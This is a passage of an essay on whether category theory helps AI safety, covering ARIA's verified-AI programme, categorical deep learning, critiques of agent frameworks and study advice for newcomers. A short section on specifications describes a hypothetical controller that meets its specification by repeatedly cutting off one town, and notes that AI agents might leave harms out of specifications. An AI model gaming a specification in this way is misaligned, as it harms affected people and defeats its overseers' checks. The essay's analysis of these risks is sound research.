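If we treat the influences as arrows, composing two of them multiplies their signs. Foxes reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce grass, so foxes indirectly increase grass. The category is directly useful here because its composite arrows are the indirect effects.

Other models don't fit this approach. Patterson (2026), in *Set-theoretic models of double theories*, notes that many quantitative models, including systems of differential equations, "cannot be usefully seen as categories in the small", meaning that it doesn't help to treat the parts of one such model as objects and arrows. He proposes letting CatColab represent these models as ordinary sets while still using category theory to organise the modelling languages. This correction from inside the project is useful because differential equations are central to the physical systems that the programme originally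 aimed to make safe.

CatColab is still in development. Carlson (2025) described version 0.2 in *CatColab 0.2* as experimental but ready for scientists to consider adopting. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced notebooks that users can combine. Version 0.6, released in June 2026, lets users build and simulate systems of polynomial differential equations, but CatColab's connection to more powerful simulation software runs only a proof of concept. The release announcement gives no figures for how many people use CatColab or what they use it for.

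Other tools are at an earlier stage. A programme notebook from the research lab Ink & Switch uses Petri nets to model an industrial gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory. It also presents alifib, an experimental language and proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with Dalrymple, a proof database called Kolm is at an early stage, and usable tools are expected by the end of 2027.

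ARIA's programme pages report no deployed system with a safety proof that uses the categorical work. In the most developed application that ARIA describes, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team then built models of supply processes and is now testing AI tools with companies. ARIA hasn't yet reported any reduction in costs or shortages, and it doesn't say whether the models depend on category theory.

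The move to cybersecurity could produce a verified system sooner, but it might provide little evidence about category theory. Ammann's main precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It used verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. seL4's developers verified it with a conventional proof assistant, without a categorical modelling language. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA likewise asks what teams can verify today with AI and existing formal methods, while the theory strand is a longer-term bet. A verified firewall would therefore support the programme's case for AI-assisted proof, but it would support the bet on category theory only if the categorical tools made it cheaper or safer.

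### Who writes the specification?

A proof is only as reliable as the model and specification it uses, and no modelling language can guarantee that these are correct. Suppose the gatekeeper proves that a controller keeps the yearly probability of a national blackout below one in a million. If the model underestimates demand during heatwaves, the real probability could be higher even though the proof is valid.

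Dalrymple anticipated part of this problem. He wanted software to compare incoming data with the model while the system runs. He also wanted a backup controller with stronger safety guarantees to take over when the main one can no longer be verified. In a heatwave, the software could detect that demand had gone outside the range the model allows.

But this wouldn't help with an incomplete specification. If the specification mentions only national blackouts, the controller could keep the grid stable by repeatedly cutting off one town. All the data would match the model, so there would be no anomaly to detect.

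The programme responds by trying to make specifications easier for people to write and check. Dalrymple expected experts to draft models with help from AI assistants, and teams of people to audit those models. He also preferred applications where scientists already understand the system and the difficulty comes from its many parts. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA therefore funds work on interfaces that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It also funds social scientists to study how the people a system affects can agree on acceptable risks. In the grid example, simulated runs might show the town's residents what the controller would do before anyone switches it on.

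This is a reasonable plan, but ARIA has not yet reported evidence that auditors using these tools notice when a large model leaves out a harm. Assume-guarantee reasoning could let them examine a model one part at a time, but it doesn't establish whether the assumptions are true. Starting with cybersecurity makes the task easier, since a published standard may already define what a cryptographic program should compute.

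AI assistance also brings back some of the original problem. Ammann lists how much the programme can gain from AI agents as an open question, because the answer depends on how reliable and aligned they are. A proof checker can reject an agent's faulty proof but can't detect a harm the agent left out of the specification.

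## What do the sceptics object to, and what are the replies?

ARIA has not yet reported a deployed safety proof that uses categorical mathematics, so its programme gives sceptics little reason to change their minds. They make four main objections: category theory restates what researchers already knew, no important result needs it, it leaves the hardest choices to the modeller, and its elegance attracts effort that would be more useful elsewhere. Deep learning is a useful test of these objections because engineers can measure whether a new neural network design beats an old one.

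### It restates what was known

In *Category Theory*, a reading list on his website, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2026) writes that he has resisted learning the subject since the mid-1990s. He knows what a category is and has solved basic exercises, but he writes, "I just don't get the point". For example, he enjoyed the explanations of mathematical tools in Robert Geroch's textbook on mathematical physics, but retained nothing from the passages showing that some collection of things forms a category.

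Shalizi is not arguing against category theory. He expects to learn it one day, and his list includes Fritz's paper on Markov kernels and the paper by Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi on causal inference. But showing that things form a category is usually easy and has few consequences by itself. His reaction suggests that a fair test is whether someone then uses the category to learn something about those things.

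Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) try to do this for neural networks in *Position*. They point out that some people describe a network by the constraints it must satisfy, such as respecting a symmetry in its data, while others describe it by the operations it performs. They propose category theory as a single theory that covers both kinds of description, and call this categorical deep learning.

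Take symmetry first. Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and one layer of a network is the linear map

f(x₁, x₂) = (ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂).

Let g be the operation that swaps the two pixels. The layer respects this symmetry, or is equivariant, if swapping before the layer gives the same result as swapping after it:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The left side is (bx₁ + ax₂, dx₁ + cx₂) and the right side is (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). They agree for every image only if a = d and b = c, so the layer has two weights to learn instead of four. For 1,000 pixels in a ring, requiring the layer to respect every shift around the ring reduces the number of weights from a million to a thousand. The result is a convolution, the kind of layer that made image recognition practical. Researchers had already derived convolutions this way in geometric deep learning, an earlier theory that uses groups (collections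 of reversible operations that can be combined).

The categorical version starts with a functor that sends a set X to the set of pairs (g, x), where g is a symmetry and x is in X. We can think of a pair as an instruction, not yet carried out, to apply g to x. Two natural transformations come with this functor. One turns x into (e, x), where e is the symmetry that changes nothing. The other merges a nested instruction, (g, (h, x)), into (gh, x). A functor with two such transformations is a monad if they satisfy laws like those for identities and composition.

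An algebra of this monad is a set with a map that carries out the instructions by sending (g, x) to g·x. The map has to respect the two transformations, so e·x = x and g·(h·x) = (gh)·x. These are the usual rules for a group acting on a set. A map between two algebras is a function f that makes this square commute:

```
 (g, x) ──────[ apply f to x ]──────▶ (g, f(x))
    │                                     │
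 carry out                            carry out
    ▼                                     ▼
   g·x ─────────────[ f ]───────────▶ f(g·x) = g·f(x)
```

The equation in the bottom right corner is the one we started with. So far the objection is correct, because the new definition gives the same layers as the old one. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the new definition also matches one that de Haan and colleagues published in 2020.

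The gain comes from changing the functor. Groups contain only reversible operations, but many algorithms discard information. A route finder, for example, keeps the shortest route and discards the others. We can instead use the functor that sends X to 1 + A × X. Each element of 1 + A × X is either a marker for "empty" or a pair of an item from A and an element of X. An algebra for this functor consists of a starting value and a rule for combining an item with a value.

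Finite lists form one such algebra. The starting value is the empty list, and the rule puts an item at the front of a list. There is exactly one map from this algebra to any other. If the other algebra is the whole numbers, with 0 as the starting value and addition as the rule, the map sends [3, 1, 4] to 3 + (1 + (4 + 0)) = 8. Programmers call this map a fold. If a network learns the rule, the fold is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time with the same weights at every step. Replacing the functor with A + X² gives networks that process binary trees.

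One definition therefore covers both convolutions and recurrent networks, while group theory covers only convolutions. The definition is more than a change of vocabulary, but engineers already had both kinds of network. Gavranović and colleagues also credit Christopher Olah with first conjecturing the link to lists and trees in 2015, using the language of functional programming. They defend their position by recovering known constraints and architectures, and they do not build a better network.

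*Categorification of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2023) makes the bolder claim that category theory gives equivariant networks a richer structure, "leading to new insights". Those insights are about how to understand and work with the networks' layers, so they too support the case for category theory as a language.

The experiments have lagged behind the theory. In a comment on Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), Gavranović cited studies suggesting that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn symmetries from data but fail to learn structured recursion. If so, building in a symmetry may help little, but building in recursion could let a network learn from fewer examples. A convincing experiment would compare a network with built-in recursion to a transformer that had the same data and computing power.

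The 2024 survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* has a section on empirical evidence for parametric lenses, which describe how networks train. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (2026) aims to implement the algebra of deep learning as well as formalise it. But when a reader asked in June 2025 which concrete machine-learning problems category theory was solving, Baez replied that it is better at solving abstract ones.

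So the sceptics are mostly right about results, but they are too dismissive of restatement. Restatement can show that an assumption was unnecessary, as it did here with the assumption that operations are reversible.

### No important result needs it

In October 2025 a master's student raised a version of this objection on a category theory forum. In *Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*, Pierre R (2025) relayed a question from the only category theory professor in his department. She asked whether AI researchers use category theory mainly as a concise language, or whether some non-trivial result about networks or algorithms depends on its theorems and would be impossible or much harder to prove without them.

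Three people gave different answers, and none of them named such a result. The only other reply was a suggestion to look at slides from that year's applied category theory conference.

Ryan Wisnesky, who runs the data-integration company Conexus AI, rejected the standard that category theory must be "essential". He said that category theory applies to compositional systems as group theory applies to symmetric ones, and that people are usually clever enough to manage without either. This is a good reply, because even the theorem about the disc and its rim, a standard example of the success of functors, has proofs that use only combinatorics. A fairer test is whether category theory helped someone prove a result sooner or more generally.

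Wisnesky's own example fails this easier test, though. He said database theorists spent years working out which logic programming languages are closed under composition, without thinking of their work as category theory. They studied composition directly and made it a major goal of their field. So a problem can be about composition without giving researchers a reason to use categories.

James Deikun thought there were probably no important AI results that essentially use category theory. But he said this reveals little about category theory, because hardly any theory applies to the AI systems people use. It would be unfair to blame category theory for a failure that every other approach shares, but some theorems about practical methods do exist. For example, Sutter and colleagues proved a theorem about distributed alignment search without using category theory.

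Baez defended applied category theory by saying that it is often useful as part of a software environment, and that its theorems often "merely show that the software makes sense". This defence is coherent, but it means that people should judge the work by whether the software is better than the alternatives.

I think the best counterexample to this objection is Liell-Cock and Staton's proof that no coarser version of their theory of named choices would work. Stating this result requires a way to talk about all the theories that obey the same rules for composition, which category theory provides. However, the theorem is about imprecise probability, and nobody has yet shown that an important alignment problem depends on it.

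### Two general theories of agents

Two papers from 2026 propose categorical frameworks for AI agents in general, so they are good places to look for a result that needs categories. De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026, working paper) want to compare designs for artificial general intelligence, such as reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and AIXI. They treat an architecture as a blueprint that specifies which modules exist, how they connect, what kinds of knowledge they use, and which constraints they must meet. They define an agent as a pair of functors that turn this blueprint into actual processes and data.

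In an appendix, De los Riscos and colleagues list 17 theorems without proofs. They say that they have not yet fully used their framework to derive non-trivial results, and that proving these theorems is essential to showing that the framework is more than a descriptive language.

Even with proofs, some of the theorems would reveal little about agents. One is a standard consequence of the Yoneda lemma, which holds in every category. It states that two objects are isomorphic exactly when all objects map to them in the same way. For whole numbers ordered by size, this means two numbers are equal if the same numbers are less than or equal to each of them. De los Riscos and colleagues describe their version as a rigorous basis for the idea that cognition emerges from how components interact. But a fact that also holds for whole numbers can't explain anything specific to cognition. The appendix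 repeats the theorem twice in slightly different forms.

According to another theorem, a translation from architecture A to architecture B turns any agent built on A into one built on B, if the translation preserves the constraints. But if B has a memory module and A doesn't, neither the agent built on A nor the theorem's assumptions determine what that module should do. The natural construction instead turns agents on B into agents on A, and a later theorem in the appendix uses that direction.

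A more interesting claim is that AIXI cannot be split into independent modules. But the theorem behind it assumes that AIXI chooses its actions through a "globally coupled" computation, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

The framework also has trouble with neural networks. De los Riscos and colleagues consider a program that learns how valuable each action is. The program can store these values separately in a table or compute them all from a network's shared weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and computes the value of action 1 as w and the value of action 2 as 2w. After a good experience with action 1, the program raises that action's value to 1.5 by raising w to 1.5. This also raises the value of action 2 from 2 to 3, whereas in a table it would have stayed at 2.

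Updating the network and then reading its values therefore gives a different result from reading its values and then updating the table, but the framework requires the two results to be the same. De los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that networks generally don't meet this requirement, and they leave a weaker version of it to future work.

*Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) represents a system by its actions and the order in which they must happen. It breaks a transformer down into 20 basic parts, such as looking up a word's vector or taking an average. It then defines a category of transformers and a category of agents. The two definitions are identical apart from their names, so they don't distinguish an agent from a transformer.

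Wang takes the underlying algebra of processes from earlier work. One of its laws concerns two processes that run side by side, one doing U and then s, the other doing V and then t. The law, which can be stated without a category, is that this is equivalent to doing U and V side by side, and then s and t side by side.

Some of the claims that do use categories are false as stated. Wang requires an arrow f between two systems to satisfy x ≤ y if and only if f(x) ≤ f(y), where ≤ is the order of actions. An arrow therefore can't send two different actions to the same action, because each would have to be ≤ the other, which would make them equal. Wang also claims that the category has a terminal object, which must have an arrow to it from every system. That object would need at least as many actions as every other system, which is impossible because for any set there is a larger one.

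Changing "if and only if" to "implies" would fix this problem but not the claim that any two systems have a product. The product would consist of pairs of actions, with one pair before another when both parts are in order. Take one system with actions 0 and 1 in sequence, and another with actions 0, 1 and 2 in sequence. Four of the six pairs have this order, with earlier pairs at the bottom:

```
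(0,2)     (1,1)
  │      ╱  │
  │    ╱    │
(0,1)     (1,0)
```

Wang's definition excludes any order that contains this N shape, so the product is not in the category. He excludes these orders so that every remaining order can be built by combining actions in sequence and in parallel.

Neither paper contains a result about agents that seems to need category theory. But the two papers are only weak evidence about the field as a whole, since Capucci and Myers proved a general theorem about combining safety certificates.

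### It leaves the hard choices to the modeller

Category theory provides tools for studying objects and arrows once someone has chosen them. An engineer who wants a network to recognise handwritten digits might design it to give the same answer when the image shifts, because a 7 is still a 7 when it moves to the left. Designing it to give the same answer for every rotation would be a mistake, because it couldn't then tell a 6 from a 9. The square for equivariant maps works equally well for shifts and rotations, so the engineer has to use knowledge of digits to choose between them.

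The choice is harder for agents because researchers don't agree on what an agent is. Shah raises a version of this objection, warning that Cartesian frames don't show how to find agents inside a neural network. The framework of de los Riscos and colleagues has a similar gap. Their proposed weaker requirement would accept a network if some change to the table explains what the network does. Whether this excludes any network depends on which explanations are allowed. Sutter and colleagues showed that in interpretability, allowing every map can make almost any match succeed.

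One can reply that every general tool has this limitation. Wisnesky's comparison with group theory fits here, because nobody expects physicists to discover nature's symmetries from group theory without experiments. Similarly, a doctor can't learn how common a disease is from probability theory alone.

Having to write down the choice of arrows also makes mistakes easier to spot. Wang's definition of an arrow was explicit enough for a reader to find the problem with it in a few lines, while an informal definition of an agent might hide a similar mistake for years. Once chosen, the arrows determine many other definitions, such as those of sums and products in Cartesian frames. These derived definitions can still be wrong for the purpose, as Garrabrant found when the tensor added environments that a team should not face.

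The objection matters more in alignment than in most fields. In the forum discussion *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Jonty Male said that agent foundations increasingly uses tools from applied category theory, including in work on natural abstractions (concepts that many different learners would arrive at) and on infra-Bayesianism. In these areas, choosing the objects and arrows is much of the problem. Category theory can help researchers check a proposed definition and work out its consequences, but they have to find the definition some other way.

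### It attracts effort that would do more elsewhere

The start-up Symbolica is the usual example. George Morgan founded it around 2022, after leaving Tesla because he doubted that existing deep-learning methods could keep scaling. The investor Vinod Khosla gave him $2 million. In comments under Baez's post, Gavranović and Lessard, then Symbolica's research leads, said the company originally planned to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. They said this plan did not involve category theory and had proved unviable.

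Symbolica turned to categorical deep learning in late 2023, shortly after Gavranović finished a PhD thesis on the subject. Its researchers wrote the position paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind. The company closed a $31 million funding round in 2024. It advertised six more jobs for category theorists and hired established ones, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani.

The arrangement didn't last. According to Baez, who wrote about the company in February 2025, Morgan was never fully convinced by category theory and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one removed from the office, and another resigned. They had signed nondisclosure agreements and no longer talk publicly about what happened, so outsiders can't easily check Baez's account.

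Neither the company's $31 million in funding nor the dispute between its founder and staff shows whether the theory is right. In 2024, Gavranović and Lessard said the company's engineers were making progress on an unusual text model, but that this work was independent of the categorical research and would be merged with it later. The model's success or failure would therefore have been poor evidence about category theory.

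In *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2024, one commenter bet against the company because of the "bitter lesson". This is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Another commenter replied that Symbolica's models would still learn from data, so the lesson wouldn't count against them as long as they could use more computing power. Someone also commented that structured methods might be valuable for writing code and proving theorems, but have a poor record on messy tasks such as classification.

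The bitter lesson is a reason for caution about any attempt to build structure into a network, including those based on category theory. Convolutions successfully build in a symmetry, but engineers found them without category theory. Rapid progress in frontier models, which was one reason ARIA cancelled its machine-learning strand, also makes a specialised architecture less likely to be worth the effort.

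People may be attracted by money rather than elegance. Baez wrote in 2025 that applied category theorists were "flocking to AI, because that's where the money is". Some of the work is practical. Wisnesky's company uses categorical methods to combine databases and check the output of language models, and VERSES employs category theorists to develop tools for approximate Bayesian inference.

The objection also assumes that these people would otherwise have done something more useful for alignment. This is doubtful for most category theorists, who came from mathematics or computer science and might never have worked on AI safety. The objection is stronger for funding, because a funder could spend the same money on testing models or studying their internals. It also applies somewhat to the few researchers already working on agent foundations. But trying a formalism need not take long. Garrabrant,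 for example, moved from Cartesian frames to finite factored sets within about a year.

Another reason for people concerned with safety to be careful about categorical deep learning is that it might succeed. Symbolica didn't present its work as AI safety research. The person who started the LessWrong discussion asked whether the company might make AI more capable without making it correspondingly easier to interpret or verify. Baez wrote in 2024 that he was less worried about hype than about what would happen if the technology worked. Gavranović and Lessard hoped that their models would be easier to interpret and verify, but that would need separate evidence. A network that learned recursion from fewer examples would be more capable even if nobody could verify what it had learned.

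## Should a newcomer to alignment learn category theory?

Most newcomers to alignment don't need category theory, and most of the others need only enough to read a few papers. The sceptics' objections are about what category theory has produced so far, but a beginner also has to consider what else they could learn in the same time.

### Advice since 2013

Nate Soares (So8res) reviewed the category theory textbook on MIRI's course list and thought learning the subject had been worth it for him because he delights in clean abstractions. He expected it to help people interested in mathematics, programming or physics, and advised everyone else to start elsewhere.

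Soares benefited most from the exercises, and the first five corrected several of his misconceptions. A lot made sense to him once he realised that a diagram commutes when all paths from one point to another have the same composite. But he already knew some type theory (the study of systems that classify the expressions of a language) and had used Haskell, a programming language built around functions. He recommended that programmers learn a language of this kind first.

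His commenters were less positive. A programmer who had worked through and understood the same book said that recommending it to people who want to program was "cargo-cult", meaning they would copy experts' habits without getting the benefit. Risto Saarelma quoted advice from a mathematics forum to take at least one course each in group theory, linear algebra and topology before category theory. Saarelma had read that category theory unifies formal proofs, topology and quantum mechanics, but couldn't do any of these by hand, so had little idea what this meant in practice.

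Other people think the prerequisites are lighter. One commenter replied that every textbook includes some examples that need no background, such as orderings. The textbook chapter *Categories* treats the idea that one must first understand a lot of mathematics as the prevailing wisdom of the past. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research*, written after six months of grant-funded study, recommends a book that teaches topology and category theory together, because the writer had struggled to find the motivation to study topology by itself.

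*Category theory without categories* (2023) offers an explanation that fits both sides. The biggest obstacle may be learning to reason with diagrams while also facing other difficulties. A course in group theory helps because it gives the learner familiar objects to use in diagrams, but a programmer could use types and functions instead, and an engineer could use matrices.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on abstraction, leaves category theory out of his *Study Guide* for people who want to work on agency and alignment. His long list includes linear algebra, causal models, information theory, economics and control theory. He warns against areas that "advertise extreme generality, but are rarely useful in practice", and thinks much high-level mathematics is like this. He also recommends breadth over depth, since a first exposure to a subject shows what questions and tools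 it offers. A reader who had followed the guide wrote four years later that category theory was the one extremely useful modelling tool missing from it.

Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* doesn't include category theory among the basics either. It lists set theory, computability and logic, probability, statistics, machine learning and AI. The guide also quotes Garrabrant, who has found the introductory class in every subfield helpful but the later ones much less so. Garrabrant also recommends learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems, one of which is Lawvere's theorem about self-reference. Both pieces of advice therefore support a first course in category theory but not a second, even though Garrabrant brought Chu spaces into agent foundations.

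### What training programmes ask for

Recent training programmes ask for mathematical ability more than for any particular subject. MATS, a ten-week fellowship in AI safety, wants people on its autumn 2026 theory track who are fluent in "proofs, probability, type theory, dynamical systems, or analogous" and willing to work on problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the task. Abram Demski, one of the track's mentors, estimates an applicant's fit by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill. He warns that an excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to tell which assumptions and theorems are interesting.

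MATS's *Agent Foundations* is an older description of a project on the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. The project required knowledge of the theory of computation, probability, general topology and functional analysis. Category theory only earned "bonus points", as did subjects such as game theory and control theory.

Dovetail (2026), an agent foundations group, is a more telling case because ARIA funds it. It says it has focused on dynamical systems, probability, information theory, measure theory and related areas. It doesn't list category theory, even among the subjects it would like to know better. It expects applicants to be ready for research at the level of graduate mathematics but requires no specific knowledge beyond that. New members need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the concepts relate to the research problems.

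### How much to learn for each kind of work

Whether a newcomer should learn category theory depends mainly on the work they want to do. Here, "reading knowledge" means being able to follow a paper's definitions and check them on a small example, and "working knowledge" means being able to prove new results. The levels and hours below are judgements and assume the learner can already write proofs.

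| Work | Level | Time | What it displaces | A paper to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical safety | none | none | nothing | Sutter and colleagues on non-linear maps |
| Interpretability | a little reading knowledge | 10 hours | a small replication | Rischel and Weichwald on abstraction error |
| Agent foundations | reading knowledge | 40 hours | part of a course in information theory | Garrabrant on controllables and observables |
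| Formal modelling and verification | working knowledge, for people who design the languages | 400 hours | a ten-week fellowship | Capucci and Myers on safety certificates |

Empirical researchers train models, run experiments on them and look for failures. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an apparently unofficial guide to Anthropic's safety fellowship, strong candidates are proficient in Python, learn quickly and can finish projects despite uncertainty. They don't need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. For someone preparing to apply, a finished experiment would be much better evidence of these abilities than knowing category theory.

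Interpretability researchers benefit from understanding the commuting square because it defines what it means for an algorithm to describe a network. Ten hours should be enough for that. They have stronger reasons to spend longer on linear algebra and causal inference. Another option is singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a model's possible settings affects what it learns. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth says this theory, or something like it, is "probably a necessary foundational tool" for understanding what networks learn. A commenter disagreed because the theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers every possible setting of the network, while real training moves from one setting to a nearby one.

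One stream on the MATS theory track studies how networks trained to predict text represent beliefs in their activations. This is close to Virgo and colleagues' question of when a machine's states count as beliefs. But applicants to the stream are asked for skills in mathematical modelling or machine-learning engineering, and the finite version of Virgo and colleagues' definition needs only ordinary probability.

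Reading knowledge of category theory is worth having in agent foundations because researchers use categorical terms in their papers and conversations. It should come after probability, computability and causal models, since without them a reader can't judge whether a categorical definition of an agent captures anything important. Forty hours of study is also a large share of a short fellowship. A Dovetail fellow who spent six of ten weeks getting up to speed would have to spend one of the remaining four on category theory.

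In formal modelling and verification, only people who design modelling languages or prove general theorems about connecting systems need a working knowledge of category theory. CatColab is meant to let scientists build models without knowing any. Someone who wants to prove a program correct should start instead with type theory and a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a proof. One commenter on Wentworth's guide recommends *Logical Foundations*, an interactive textbook that teaches logic this way.

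### A minimum kit

Reading knowledge requires about five groups of ideas, which a learner can study in this order:

1. Categories, isomorphisms and duality. These are enough to see why swapping an agent with its environment reverses every morphism between frames.
2. Products and coproducts, defined by universal properties. Cartesian frames use them to explain observation.
3. Functors and natural transformations, which describe changes in the level of detail.
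4. Commuting squares, which test whether a coarse model is faithful.
5. String diagrams, including copying and discarding, which papers on categorical probability use in place of formulas.

A newcomer can put off adjoint functors, general limits, monads and the Yoneda lemma until they read a paper that uses them. People who need a working knowledge of category theory should learn all four, then lenses and double categories.

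A road map is a good first example of a category because it needs no other mathematics. The towns are objects and the routes are arrows. Joining two routes end to end is composition, and staying put is the identity. We can count two routes between the same towns as equal if they have the same length. The result is still a category, because adding the same stretch of road to two routes of equal length keeps their lengths equal. But we can't count all routes under 10 km between the same towns as equal, and all longer ones as equal. Routes of 2 km and 9 km would then count as equal, but adding the same 3 km stretch to each gives routes of 5 km and 12 km, which would not.

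Sprayberry (2024), a self-taught beginner, asked a category theory forum for help in *born yesterday, wanna-be mathematician/programmer*. Baez suggested Paolo Perrone's introduction, then Fong and Spivak's textbook, then the books by Tom Leinster and Emily Riehl, all free online. Perrone's introduction and selected chapters of Fong and Spivak should be enough for reading knowledge.

Baez also told Sprayberry that he became passionate about real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, only when he saw how it helped him understand light, heat and gravity. The same is probably true of category theory. A learner who starts with one paper they want to understand will know which chapters they need and when to stop.

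### Two exercises

The first exercise is about duality. A guard can lock a door or leave it open, and a thief can come or stay away. The thief succeeds only if the door is open. With the guard as the agent, the Cartesian frame is:

| | thief comes | thief stays away |
|---|---|---|
| lock | safe | safe |
| leave open | robbed | safe |

Find the dual frame, and work out what each agent can ensure. Is the dual isomorphic to the original?

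To find the dual, we turn the rows into columns, which makes the thief the agent:

| | lock | leave open |
|---|---|---|
| thief comes | safe | robbed |
| thief stays away | safe | safe |

The guard can ensure "safe" by locking the door and the thief can ensure it by staying away, but neither can ensure "robbed" alone. The two frames are isomorphic because every entry agrees when we match "lock" with "thief stays away" and "leave open" with "thief comes". So the guard and the thief have the same power over what happens. We think of them as opposites because they want different things, but a frame doesn't include preferences.

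The second exercise is about abstraction. A counter shows a number from 0 to 5. It goes up by one every second and returns to 0 after 5. We sort the six numbers into two non-empty groups and describe the counter only by its current group. For which groupings does the current group always determine the next group?

There are 31 ways to split the six numbers into two groups, but only separating the even numbers from the odd ones works. If some number and the next were in the same group, the rule for that group would have to be "stay in this group". The counter would then never leave it, and since the counter passes through all six numbers, the other group would be empty. Every step must therefore change the group, which separates the even numbers from the odd ones.

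This is a commuting square, because moving the counter and then finding its group gives the same result as finding its group and then applying the coarse rule. Separating 0, 1 and 2 from 3, 4 and 5 fails, because moving the counter keeps 0 in its group but takes 2 out of it. Somebody might still care about this grouping, for example if an alarm goes off at 3, but they would then need to keep more detail.

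### When to stop

A learner who can do these exercises but sees no use for them has a good reason to stop. Shalizi is in roughly this position and is waiting until he finds a use for category theory. Soares gives similar advice about all of MIRI's guide, telling readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

Wentworth recommends keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and testing each new tool on one of them. Category theory passes if it leads the learner to a question they hadn't thought to ask, or shows that two definitions they thought were different are the same. If it only lets them restate the problem with objects and arrows, they should try something else. Someone aiming for reading knowledge can probably stop after 20 hours without a success.

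It is also a bad sign if a learner keeps moving to more general textbooks without returning to the paper they wanted to read. But someone who doesn't understand the examples may, like Saarelma, need to learn some topology or probability first, and more category theory won't help.

### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems can now do much of the work that mathematics students spend years learning. Numina, which develops AI for mathematics, reports that its agent solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. It also says the agent translated 90% of a research article into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

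Being able to write the routine proofs common in category theory is less valuable when an AI system can write them quickly. Showing that something is a functor, for instance, usually means checking two equations. A newcomer can therefore test a proposed definition without first becoming expert in the subject. An attempt to prove Wang's claim that every system has an arrow to one terminal system would have failed in Lean, because the claim is false.

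But both of Numina's examples began with statements that people had already chosen. The Putnam problems were already written, and the research article contained its own definitions. In agent foundations, the definitions are often the hardest part. Lean can check a theorem about every object that meets a definition of "agent", even if that definition includes things that clearly aren't agents. If proofs become easy to produce, skill at choosing definitions and finding counterexamples should become more valuable, at least for a while.

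Newcomers still need to write proofs. People learn what a definition implies partly by trying to prove things with it, as Soares did with his exercises. MATS also still asks for fluency in proofs. Demski thinks that someone with excellent philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit, but would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs. A sensible compromise is to prove a few basic results by hand, leave the repetitive ones to software, and spend the time saved on examples.

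People who are good at choosing definitions may not keep their advantage either. Another MATS stream aims to make AI models better at conceptual work, where there is no clear right answer but people can still make progress through argument. If it succeeds, models could help choose definitions as well as prove theorems. This makes spending 400 hours on category theory riskier than spending 40, because the skill would have to stay useful for longer to justify the time.

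### Who pays for this work

Few employers pay for category theory in AI safety, and many of the jobs depend on ARIA, whose programme should end in late 2027. Baez also lists companies that employ category theorists for other AI work, including SandboxAQ, where Tai-Danae Bradley is a research mathematician. She has applied category theory to natural language processing.

Jobs at start-ups can be less secure. In 2024, Symbolica's research leads wrote under Baez's post that they wanted experts in category theory with a strong interest in deep learning, or the reverse. Less than a year later, Baez cited the company as a warning that people whose idea attracts investment can still lose their jobs.

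Agent foundations is small too. Iliad planned for about 35 people at the field's March conference, according to *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes an earlier round with only four fellows. Its author rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics and others because they knew so much that he couldn't help them.

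Dovetail's two later calls show how funding can affect a career. Dovetail (2025) offered ten weeks of work that it might extend to a full year. The 2026 call offered ten weeks at £30 an hour, or £12,000 for someone working full time. Applicants had to live in the UK, and fellows had to finish by mid-August because of the grant's conditions. Dovetail could extend the work only if it found the money.

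People with more general mathematical skills can apply to more funders. MATS (2026) pays $5,000 a month plus housing and travel, and most of its tracks don't involve category theory. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* pays summer fellows $20,000 to $30,000 for ten weeks and offers seed grants of up to $100,000. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Summer Fellowship* (2026) lists seven placements this year, in an area that includes automated theorem proving and formal verification. However, these fellowships support AI for mathematics rather than AI safety specifically.

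The US defence agency DARPA could also fund mathematicians who study systems of agents. Its *MATHBAC* call offers up to $2 million per award in its first phase for mathematics and systems theory that help autonomous agents make scientific discoveries. Compositional systems theory might fit. But the stated goal is to accelerate discovery as well as understand it, so someone who wants to work on safety would need to check what a particular project is for.

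Timing is another reason not to learn category theory mainly to get a job. Someone who started now and studied eight hours a week would reach 400 hours in about 50 weeks. That would be autumn 2027, shortly before ARIA's programme is due to end. Most mathematicians who already know the subject would probably gain more from learning machine learning or causal inference than from more category theory.
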